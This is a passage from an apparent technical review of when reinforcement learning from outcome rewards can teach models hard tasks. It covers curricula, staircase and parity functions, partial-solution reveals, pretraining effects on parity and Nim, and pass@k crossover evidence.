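| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first only the five-step problems provide a usable gradient. Because all lengths share the same attention weights, practice on short problems also makes the steps of longer ones more reliable. By the time Δ reaches 0.99, the 45-step problems contribute almost as much as the short ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model progresses from easy to hard problems without anyone scheduling them in that order.

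They proved that training moves smoothly from shorter to longer problems if each length is a moderate multiple of the one before. The longer problems then begin to earn rewards while the shorter ones still provide a gradient. If the multiple is very large, the reward on the longer problems stays near zero until the shorter ones are almost perfect, and then jumps. This plateau lasts longer by a factor that is a power of the number of possible states, but it ends. The result is compatible with Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, which allows a wide gap between easy and hard examples. The gap slows training without making the time exponential, although a developer with a fixed budget may see no difference.

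In a synthetic experiment with 96 states, training on problems of a single length worked at 5 steps but produced no improvement at 15 or 45. With a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress spread from the short problems to the longer ones. With a mixture of only 5 and 35 steps, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero, even though 35 steps is fewer than 45.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when language models learned to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training data mixed every length from three to nine digits, the lengths became learnable one after another, but the model made no progress on nine digits when the mixture contained only three, six and nine.

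The comparison for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is less convincing. Its small-gap mixture ended at 10 digits and its large-gap mixture at 18, so the greater length alone could explain the failure. Huang and colleagues also varied only the number of steps, whereas a harder problem in practice may need a rare skill that no easier problem involves. In that case, training on the easier problems may not help.

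### Partial solutions that correlate with success

A single problem can also contain its own easier stages. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of 30 bits, written as +1 and −1:

Parity: x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

Staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

The staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ and the parity x₁x₂⋯x₁₀, which is the staircase's last term, depend on the same ten bits. The same five-layer network learned the staircase with almost no error but made no progress on the parity, because x₁ alone correlates with the staircase but not with the parity. Once the network responds to x₁, it needs only one more bit to learn x₁x₂, and so on. Abbe and colleagues measured these terms during training and found that the network learned them in this order.

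Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure difficulty by the "leap", the largest number of new bits the network has to find at once. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 10 for the parity. They conjecture that training with d input bits takes roughly d^(leap − 1) steps, and at least d. For a parity of 8 bits out of 100, the estimate is about 10^14 steps. Adding the product of the first four bits to the target halves the leap from 8 to 4 and reduces the estimate to about a million steps. They prove a version of this for a restricted class of functions with normally distributed inputs.

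An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), covers two-layer networks, in a certain limit, when the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. It proves that a leap of 1 is necessary for learning and, apart from rare exceptions, sufficient. These networks can learn z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ from that many examples, but not z₁z₂z₃ alone.

These theorems are about supervised learning with numerical targets, so they apply to outcome reward only by analogy. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a low stair is a partial solution that makes success more likely even while the rest of the policy is poor. A 0/1 reward on a hidden parity has no such stairs. Partial credit, such as the share of software tests a program passes, can add some, but it may also lead the policy towards a second-best answer, as in coverage collapse.

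### The globality barrier

Leaps describe functions of independent bits. For other inputs, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues define the globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that a learner has to consider together to get usable information about the answer, if it also knows how often each token occurs. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows.

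The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the connections among 2n points, which form either one large ring or two rings of n points each. The learner has to decide whether two given points are in the same ring. When there is only one ring, these points are always n steps apart. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with ten million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

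Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved the "only if" part for a variant of the cycle task. The "if" part is more doubtful, because the parity of an entire string counts as easy by this measure (the number of ones determines it), yet Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent fails to learn it in networks with one hidden layer.

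Written steps can lower the barrier if training shows the model what to write. For a parity, the steps can be the running result after each relevant bit. Each result depends on two earlier tokens, so the globality degree falls to 2. For the cycle task, the model can follow the connections from one point to the next, which lowers the degree to 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily with these steps. But if the model writes steps and is trained only on the final answer, the barrier remains. Abbe and colleagues proved this for the same variant of the cycle task.

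Ran-Milo and colleagues' models did learn to follow chains from outcome reward alone, but the successful training sets for chain identification included easy instances, whereas the cycle task contains only hard ones. If the starting point is one step from the end, a single arrow reveals the answer, so a mixture with enough such examples has a low globality degree.

Supervising a model's steps doesn't guarantee that it will learn a method that works at other lengths. A model trained on 6-step paths in the cycle task failed on 12-step paths. It succeeded when Abbe and colleagues let it see only the question and its latest step, which forced it to apply the same rule at each step. With a similar format, models that had learned parity on up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

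### Bringing the first reward closer

In other tasks, the policy hardly ever produces a complete solution, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) examines this with a simple agent that learns to intercept a target using REINFORCE. Starting with easier versions of the task hardly helped when the agent often received informative rewards. But when such rewards were rare, the agent sometimes couldn't learn without the easier versions, especially if it also had to minimise effort, which created bad local optima.

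A direct remedy is to reveal most of a solution and let the model finish it. At first the model only has to get the last step right. Once it has learned that step, training can hide the one before it, which turns one large search into a series of small ones. AdaBack, the method introduced in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025), adjusts how much of the solution to reveal separately for each problem. It reveals more when the average reward is below a threshold, usually 0.5, and less when the reward is above it.

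Amani and colleagues tested this on a task called chain-of-parities. The input is a string of L bits, X₁ to X_L. For each position i, the model writes a bit Yᵢ, which it may choose freely, and then a bit Zᵢ, which has to satisfy

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ

where ⊕ is addition modulo 2 and Z₀ = 0. Each Zᵢ after the first is thus a parity of three earlier bits, a degree-3 parity, but the model doesn't know which three. With L = 16, a model that guesses gets the whole output right once in 65,536 attempts.

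If training reveals everything up to Z₁₅, the model has to write only Y₁₆ and Z₁₆. Two of the four possible continuations are correct, so a guess succeeds half the time. If Y₁₆ = 0 goes with Z₁₆ = 1, for example, then Y₁₆ = 1 goes with Z₁₆ = 0. Because both earn the reward after the same prefix, the model can learn that Y₁₆ is one of the three relevant bits. Finding the other two is a degree-2 parity problem. With 47 bits visible, the number of candidates falls from 16,215 triples to 1,035 pairs.

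In theory, learning a degree-3 parity takes on the order of L² examples and a degree-2 parity only about L, ignoring logarithmic factors. These estimates can't establish that the 1,024 training examples were too few for degree 3, because L² is only 256 and the theory doesn't specify the constants. The experiment is better evidence. A one-billion-parameter Llama model first learned from the 1,024 solutions and then trained with ordinary outcome reward. Its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount for a correctly formatted but wrong answer. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An older method that trains on fixed pieces of the solutions in no particular order reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

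The gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the same model, first trained on worked solutions, scored 43.2% with AdaBack and 36.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. A three-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with AdaBack, scoring 70.7% against 72.7%. AdaBack helped that model much more when pairs of problems were joined into one. Without prior training on solutions, the model scored 0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 49.2% with AdaBack. Amani and colleagues found no benefit from AdaBack where models soon solved nearly all the problems with ordinary training.

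Hints work for the same reason. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds guided attempts when all the unguided ones fail. If p is the success rate without guidance and s the rate with it, K unguided and K_g guided attempts include at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g)

If an unguided attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and a guided one with probability s = 0.2, eight attempts of each kind have an 83% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 1.6% for sixteen unguided attempts. In a simulation with both easy and hard problems, GRPO without guidance learned the easy ones but made no progress on the hard ones, so mixing in easy problems isn't always enough.

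A model trained with hints can outperform the model that supplied them. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of mathematics problems with images, models trained with hints reached about 52% on a set of hard problems, while the teacher model scored 27.9%. Imitating the teacher early in training had much the same effect as hints. Combining the two was redundant because both solve the problem of groups in which every rollout fails.

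Many problems are still too hard for models to solve. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) replaces them with reformulated versions and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

The table matches each obstacle with a remedy that has worked in at least one experiment. Several remedies require something that outcome reward doesn't provide, such as worked solutions or easier problems.

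| Feature of the task | What blocks learning | Remedy that worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every training problem is long | Early mistakes make the result almost random, so the average gradient is close to zero | Mixing in easier problems that need the same method | Ran-Milo and colleagues, equations modulo 2 |
| Difficulty rises in large jumps | Harder problems give no signal until the easier ones are nearly perfect | Adding intermediate levels | Huang and colleagues, multiplication |
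| No part of the solution is useful alone | The gradient doesn't distinguish correct parts from wrong ones | Adding intermediate terms to the target (in supervised learning) | Abbe and colleagues, staircase functions |
| The answer depends on many inputs together | Small groups of inputs carry almost no information | Supervising intermediate steps | Abbe and colleagues, parity and the cycle task |
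| Complete solutions are extremely rare | Every rollout in a group fails | Revealing part of a known solution, then gradually less | Amani and colleagues, chain-of-parities |

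## Does pretraining remove the limit on parity and Nim?

A language model has already trained on textbooks, forum answers and computer code before reinforcement learning begins. By contrast, the lower bounds for parity assume a learner with no hint about which bits matter, and the self-play programs started Nim knowing only the rules. If the training text contains worked solutions, a model can learn the steps by imitation, and reinforcement learning then only has to make the model use them. But no text contains a parity rule that someone has just picked at random, so a model that has read about parity may still be unable to find the hidden subset of bits from reward.

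### Learning from supervised steps

Writing out the running parity makes the problem easy because each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of any k hidden positions out of d in a single gradient update when the training data include the intermediate steps. The calculation writes bits as ±1, multiplies the relevant ones in pairs, then multiplies the products in pairs until one number remains. Eight relevant bits give seven products. In their setup, the training loss compares each product with its correct value, and the model receives the correct earlier products as input while it learns the next one.

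This is because each step has a correlation that the gradient can detect. Suppose the correct value for one step is the product of bits a and b. Before training, the model attends equally to all positions, and its output is roughly a constant plus a multiple of the square of their average. Squaring the average produces the products of all pairs of bits, and only the product of a and b correlates with the correct value. The gradient therefore favours those two positions from the start. With 16 bits, the first step requires finding one of 120 pairs, whereas learning the whole parity at once requires finding one of 12,870 sets of eight.

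Kim and Suzuki also analyzed a version in which the model builds on its own earlier products instead of the correct ones. It still learns in a logarithmic number of updates if a filter uses extra data to detect uninformative steps and blanks out whatever depends on them. They proved that, without supervision of the steps, gradient methods with slightly inaccurate gradients fail when k grows in proportion to d. But whoever writes the supervised steps must already know the subset.

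### When worked solutions are rare

Most text that states an answer doesn't show how to get it. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this using the parity of d-bit strings. A fraction p of their training examples showed the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token, then switched to reinforcement learning.

With 50 bits and p = 0.25, the model's most likely answer was still right only half the time after about 10 million examples. GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, then raised the model's accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many examples.

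The model had in fact learned the steps before reinforcement learning began. This became visible when Tsilivis and colleagues sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). The model then wrote a long answer with probability p, as often as the training data did, and its long answers were correct. Otherwise it gave a short answer, which was a guess. Its accuracy was therefore

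p · 1 + (1 − p) · ½ = (p + 1) / 2

or 62.5% for p = 0.25.

Greedy decoding conceals this ability whenever p is below 1/3. A long answer begins with the first bit of the string, because that is the running parity after one bit. A short answer consists of the parity of the whole string, which the model can't predict, so it matches the first bit half the time. The first bit is thus the more likely opening token, with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. The model must then either continue or stop. Among training examples that open with the first bit, the share that continue is

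p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The probability of continuing after the first bit is more than one half only if p is more than 1/3. For p = 0.25 it is 0.4, so the greedy model writes the first bit, stops, and is right half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments.

Reinforcement learning makes long answers more common because they succeed more often. The arithmetic is simplest for STaR, which trains the model on its own correct attempts. STaR keeps all the long attempts but only half the short ones, so each round raises the share of long answers from p to 2p/(1 + p) and doubles the odds of a long answer. The table shows this idealised calculation for a model that initially gives long answers 5% of the time.

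| Round | Long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |

This also explains why the answers grow from one token to 50 in the experiment, although the reward doesn't depend on length. And it explains why the averaging failure disappears. When p = 0.25, 40% of the successful attempts are long and none of the failures are, so the updates from different successes no longer cancel.

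The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. Even if one example in a million is a worked solution, 19 rounds are enough to pass the threshold. But the resources needed for pretraining and for each round grow as a power of 1/p. If p were 2^−50, only about one in every 10^15 examples would be a worked solution. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore require that the share of worked solutions not shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows.

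The proof covers a simplified model made of linear predictors. It uses a process reward, which checks the whole chain of steps, so it doesn't establish that outcome reward is enough. The evidence for outcome reward comes from the transformer experiments, where it worked with GRPO and REINFORCE but made STaR unstable at high sampling temperatures.

### What the text has to contain

This whole account depends on the assumption that the pretraining data already contain correct demonstrations, even if they are rare. Tsilivis and colleagues state this assumption openly and consider it a natural way to view internet-scale data. If there are none (p = 0), long answers have no advantage over short ones, and the average update again contains almost no information about which bits matter.

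The model must also learn from the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early, the parity model's answers sometimes got longer without becoming correct. They found the same limit when they trained small transformers to multiply. With five-digit numbers and 25% worked solutions, greedy accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% during reinforcement learning. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked solutions, all three runs failed because the model never learned the long format.

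The threshold for multiplication was close to 1/2 instead of 1/3 because of how the answers are formatted. A short answer to a multiplication problem begins with a special marker, so the first token determines the format, and greedy decoding picks the more common one.

In an experiment closer to practice, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it to the level of a model fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that the later gains drew on the original pretraining, but this is harder to verify than the parity result because the experiment did not control the pretraining data.

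Correct demonstrations can also be hard to learn from if they come from different sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem that is easy to learn from one teacher's worked solutions. It then considers two teachers who use different methods, always reach the same correct answers, and each contribute solutions to different questions. The learner knows which teacher wrote each solution, so it can imitate either one on the questions that teacher tends to solve. But on a new question it may be unable to tell which imitation to trust. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing in the worst case. The difficulty goes away if the learner can choose questions and ask a particular teacher to solve them. A language model's pretraining text has far more than two authors, but we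 can't tell from a worst-case theorem how much this matters in practice.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested a model with three billion parameters that had to keep track of a parity without writing anything down. The model had received no training on the task, but a linear classifier reading its internal activations could recover the current parity 75% of the time over eight steps, compared with 50% by chance. Over 24 steps, results after training varied so much between runs that the paper excluded parity from its comparison of model sizes. Pretraining seems to give a model a head start on short parities, but not a general method that works without written steps.

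### Language models at Nim

In Nim, learning the rule is a separate problem from representing it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with the nim-sum rule written directly into its weights. With three heaps of up to seven counters, the network wins from all 448 winning positions. A language model can instead learn the rule from text, since the nim-sum is a standard example in mathematics and programming.

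*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Jeong et al., 2025) compared Nim with less familiar impartial games. In Fibonacci Nim, a player may take at most twice as many counters as the opponent just took. In Kayles, players knock down pins, which can split a row in two. Each test position had exactly one winning move. The table shows how often five language models found that move when prompted to reason before acting.

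| Model | Nim | Fibonacci Nim | Kayles | Chomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 33% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 33% | 12% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 42% | 57% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 35% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 42% | 47% | 8% |

The Sprague–Grundy theorem applies to all four games, so a model that could work out Grundy numbers should not do so much better at Nim than at the other three. The gap suggests that the models had learned the rule for Nim in particular. When Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini formulate a general strategy before choosing a move, its score at Nim rose from 75% to 100%, so it had apparently learned the rule but didn't always use it.

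Chomp has no known formula for general boards, which may explain the low scores there. Fibonacci Nim does have one. The player writes the heap as a sum of non-consecutive Fibonacci numbers and takes the smallest. So a published rule isn't always enough. The models may have seen this rule too rarely or had trouble applying it, and the scores don't show which.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine newer models on a version of Nim in which whoever takes the last counter loses. Good play still follows the nim-sum until only heaps of one are left. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, made no mistakes, and neither did three of the smaller ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5.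 Of the other smaller models, GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move 99.3% of the time, GPT-OSS 120B 98.0% and GPT-5 nano 95.5%.

To test whether the models depended on the familiar wording, Rada and Lisý disguised the game in three ways. Players dimmed light bulbs, added stones until the piles reached fixed sizes, or moved characters across a grid to escape a danger. The strongest models still played almost perfectly. Only GLM-5.2's score dropped, to 99.2% in the version with added stones. The smaller models also did worst on that version, where GPT-OSS fell to 91.7%.

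But the models often recognised Nim despite the disguises. Even in the version with added stones, summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned the game by name 76% of the time, and GLM-5.2's did so 71% of the time. The true recognition rates may be higher, since a model can recognise a game without naming it. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that a model that recognises Nim can fall back on a memorised strategy. The experiment shows that the models can translate an unfamiliar description into a familiar game, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they could have discovered the nim-sum.

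The starting position also leads to only 384 possible positions, few enough that a model could work through part of the game in its chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably didn't need to, since it used only about 700 tokens per move, a third as many as GPT-5.4. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that it computed the nim-sum directly.

The same three models each played ten games of Connect Four against a tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end. They lost all 30 games, making about ten moves per game on average. Self-play shows the opposite pattern, since it succeeds at chess and Go but failed when Zhou and Riis tried it on Nim with seven heaps. Language models have a short formula for Nim but no comparable formula for Connect Four.

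A model that has read the formula may still not learn to use it with further training. Villani, Daniels and colleagues, in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, studied how performance develops when models train on Nim in ordinary language. Performance can level off at a heuristic, a simplified version of the winning strategy. For example, in the one-heap game where players take up to three counters, the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. A model that has learned only to leave an even number will correctly take two from a heap of six, but from a heap of seven it may take either one or three, and only three wins. If the different kinds of winning position are equally common, the model finds the right move two thirds of the time.

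Such a heuristic can help the model learn the full rule, as the low-degree terms of a staircase function do, or training can get stuck on it as a second-best strategy. Villani and colleagues found that the choice of curriculum can lead the model to learn a heuristic or help it avoid one.

### Rules that no text contains

Nim's rule is the same for everybody, so a model can read about it. In a hidden parity problem, someone picks a random subset of 100 bits. A textbook can explain what parity is and how to compute it, but not which bits were picked.

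*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of rule on 100-bit strings. The label was the parity of all 100 bits, of the first 50, or of 3 or 10 bits chosen at random. One approach fine-tuned small pretrained models on 200 labelled strings. In another, a large language model saw 100 labelled strings and wrote up to five Python programs that might have produced the labels. Another 100 strings were used to pick the best program, and the model's weights never changed. The table gives accuracy on new strings, and "with tools" means the model could run code while working on the problem.

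| Method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | 3 random bits | 10 random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned small model | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, no tools | 100% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-Thinking labels strings directly, with tools | 99% | 88% | 75% | 79% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that pretraining helps with known rules but not with hidden ones. The parity of the whole string is an obvious guess for anyone who has read about bit strings, and the validation examples confirm it. GPT-5-Thinking found that rule without running code, but did no better than chance when it had to identify three random positions.

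The fine-tuned models had only one to two billion parameters and saw few examples, so their failure is weak evidence on its own. Singhal and colleagues also trained a 75-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity. It labelled all its training strings correctly, but only 50.7% of new ones. They proved a lower bound on the number of examples that gradient training needs, but it is too weak to explain this result. Up to a constant, the bound is the square root of the number of candidate subsets, divided by 2^b, where b is the number of bits of precision in each gradient entry. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, so the bound is roughly 16,000 examples with 8-bit precision and only about 60 with 16-bit precision.

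### Storing examples and running code

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking with tools both found the ten hidden bits from fewer examples than any of the gradient-trained models had. This is consistent with the SQ bound, which applies to weight updates from large batches but not to an agent that keeps the examples in its context or in a file, where it can use Gaussian elimination. Kim and Suzuki's impossibility result likewise assumes a model that processes each example separately.

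A hundred examples are just about enough here. They give 100 equations in 100 unknowns, and for random strings there is a better than 99% chance that at most four subsets satisfy them all. The true subset is easy to pick out because it has ten members, while a wrong one would typically have about fifty. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which algorithm the models used. Testing all 17 trillion ten-member subsets would be slow, but Gaussian elimination takes a fraction of a second. Another fast method would list the 75 million sets of five positions and look for two that together explain the labels.

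Access to code wasn't enough by itself. Singhal and colleagues gave the same model and tools to MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, two existing agent systems that automate machine learning, and both stayed at about 50% accuracy on the ten-bit parity. These systems train standard predictors on the data, and that kind of learner can't solve the problem. An agent gets past the SQ bound only if it looks for an explicit rule.

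An agent could do the same under outcome reward if it recorded every string, its own answer and the grade. Standard reinforcement learning discards that record, because each rollout starts with an empty context and only the averaged update to the weights carries over to the next. Whether an agent can learn a hidden rule from grades can therefore depend on whether it keeps the record.

Training could still teach an agent to solve such problems. Suppose each task has a new hidden subset and allows enough attempts within a single context to identify it. The agent then only needs to learn to collect examples and run elimination, without storing any particular subset in its weights. Textbooks describe this method, so pretraining may give it a reasonable probability from the start, and whether the agent learns to use it becomes a question of coverage. Once the agent has found a subset, its program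 can also write out the running parity for as many strings as a developer wants, and a transformer learns parity easily when supervised on those steps.

Code also makes small games easier. A short program that works backwards from the empty board can solve even the seven-heap version of Nim in seconds, without using the nim-sum. The same program with different rules would solve Kayles or a small Chomp board, where the language models without code did badly. For boards too large to enumerate, the agent would have to find a pattern in the small cases and extend it.

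Two kinds of hidden rule remain difficult even for an agent with code. The first is a rule that the examples don't help the agent guess. In another of Singhal and colleagues' tasks, the label was a parity based on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. A program for it takes only a few lines, and the validation examples would have confirmed a correct guess immediately. But the labels look random to anyone who hasn't thought of SHA-256, and every method stayed close to 50% accuracy.

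The other difficulty is noise. With 30 unknown bits and 10% of the labels wrong, a set of 30 equations has no errors about 4% of the time. An agent can draw different sets from a larger pool, solve each one and test the result on spare examples. Most such sets don't have a unique solution, so it would need about 80 tries, which is still quick. With 100 unknown bits and 25% of the labels wrong, this would take around ten trillion tries, and no efficient alternative is known.

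## Can outcome reward teach a language model what it could not do before?

When Tsilivis and colleagues' models learned parity from outcome reward, they could already write correct solutions, and training only made them do so every time. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning in large language models likewise does little more than amplify solutions the base model already produces occasionally. Others report that it can teach a model to solve problems it never solved before. Both sides rely heavily on pass@k for large k. The amplification side counts a problem as already solvable if the base model solves it at least once in several hundred attempts.

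### The evidence for amplification

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

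In two tests, the trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. A base model with seven billion parameters found the correct answer to 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

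Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model gives to the trained model's solutions, averaged over tokens. It was about as high as for the answers the base model is most likely to write itself. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model is very unlikely to take. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity, the usual form of this average, by less than 2%.

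By contrast, after training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed clearly ahead of its base version as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew. A stronger model's solutions can introduce methods that the student would hardly ever have tried.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues take the same side of the dispute in *Echo Chamber* (2025), writing in the subtitle that reinforcement learning "amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining". Yue and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that models' tendency to check and revise their reasoning comes from the base model.

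However, base models do not win on every benchmark. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models were still ahead of the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows results for one of these algorithms, GRPO, over a longer run. The new problems come from the same collection as the training problems.

| | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
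|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model had lost less than one percentage point on the new problems, or about seven of 821. After 450 steps, it had lost about 43 problems. Over those last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Each step used 128 of the 2,000 training problems, so by the end training had gone through each one about 29 times. Some of the late decline may therefore come from training too long on so few problems.

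### Which crossovers are real?

When two pass@k curves cross at large k, the difference between them usually depends on a handful of problems, so it can easily be due to chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger k on the same problems.

Yang applied this test to nine public models at standard limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied. The curves for all four crossed visibly, but only one passed the test, narrowly, and it no longer passed after a correction for running several tests. The other crossovers could still be real, because in a simulation based on a model called ProRL, the test would have confirmed a real crossover only 14% of the time.

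The limit on answer length matters too. The base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens in 31% of its answers, and DeepScaleR itself did so in 12%. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so the limit hid much of what the base model could do. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

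Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with the longest limit and 128 attempts per problem. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
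| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Crossovers happen in some models but not all, and the ones here are small compared with the gains at k = 1. The models differ in training as well as size, so we can't tell from the table whether larger models are less prone to this loss.

Yang came closer to isolating the effect of the training method in a controlled experiment, training one base model with four versions of GRPO and, separately, on written solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, although differences this small could be chance. The model trained on written solutions was still 24 problems ahead of the base model, a statistically significant difference. With one attempt per problem, however, it had improved only about half as much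 as one of the GRPO models.

### Why a higher pass@1 can lower pass@k

Reinforcement learning can affect equally hard problems differently. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

At k = 128, DeepScaleR has a deficit because it lost 33 problems and gained about 12. A lost problem is one that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. Some losses and gains are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. But on many of the lost problems, the trained models gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their attempts. For nine persistently lost problems, Yang had ProRL continue from the opening of a correct solution by the base model. Even when given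 the first 4,096 tokens, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's model, a policy is a probability distribution over a fixed set of strategies shared across problems. Training multiplies the probability of strategy j by exp(τ fⱼ), where fⱼ is the strategy's average success rate and τ measures the amount of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Strategies that work on many problems therefore gain probability at the expense of the others.

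Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems and strategy B always solves the other 20%. The base model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the trained model uses A 99% of the time.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 56.0% | 79.4% |
| pass@2 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| pass@3 | 90.6% | 80.6% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 81.9% |

In this example, each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. Liu calls this exclusive specialisation and proves that, when it holds, every increase in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. A crossover also requires that the base model's hardest problems be solvable only by strategies whose average success rate is below the base model's pass@1. Here that strategy is B, which averages 20%. Training then lowers the success rate on the hardest problems even further, and the base model has the higher pass@k once k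 is large enough.

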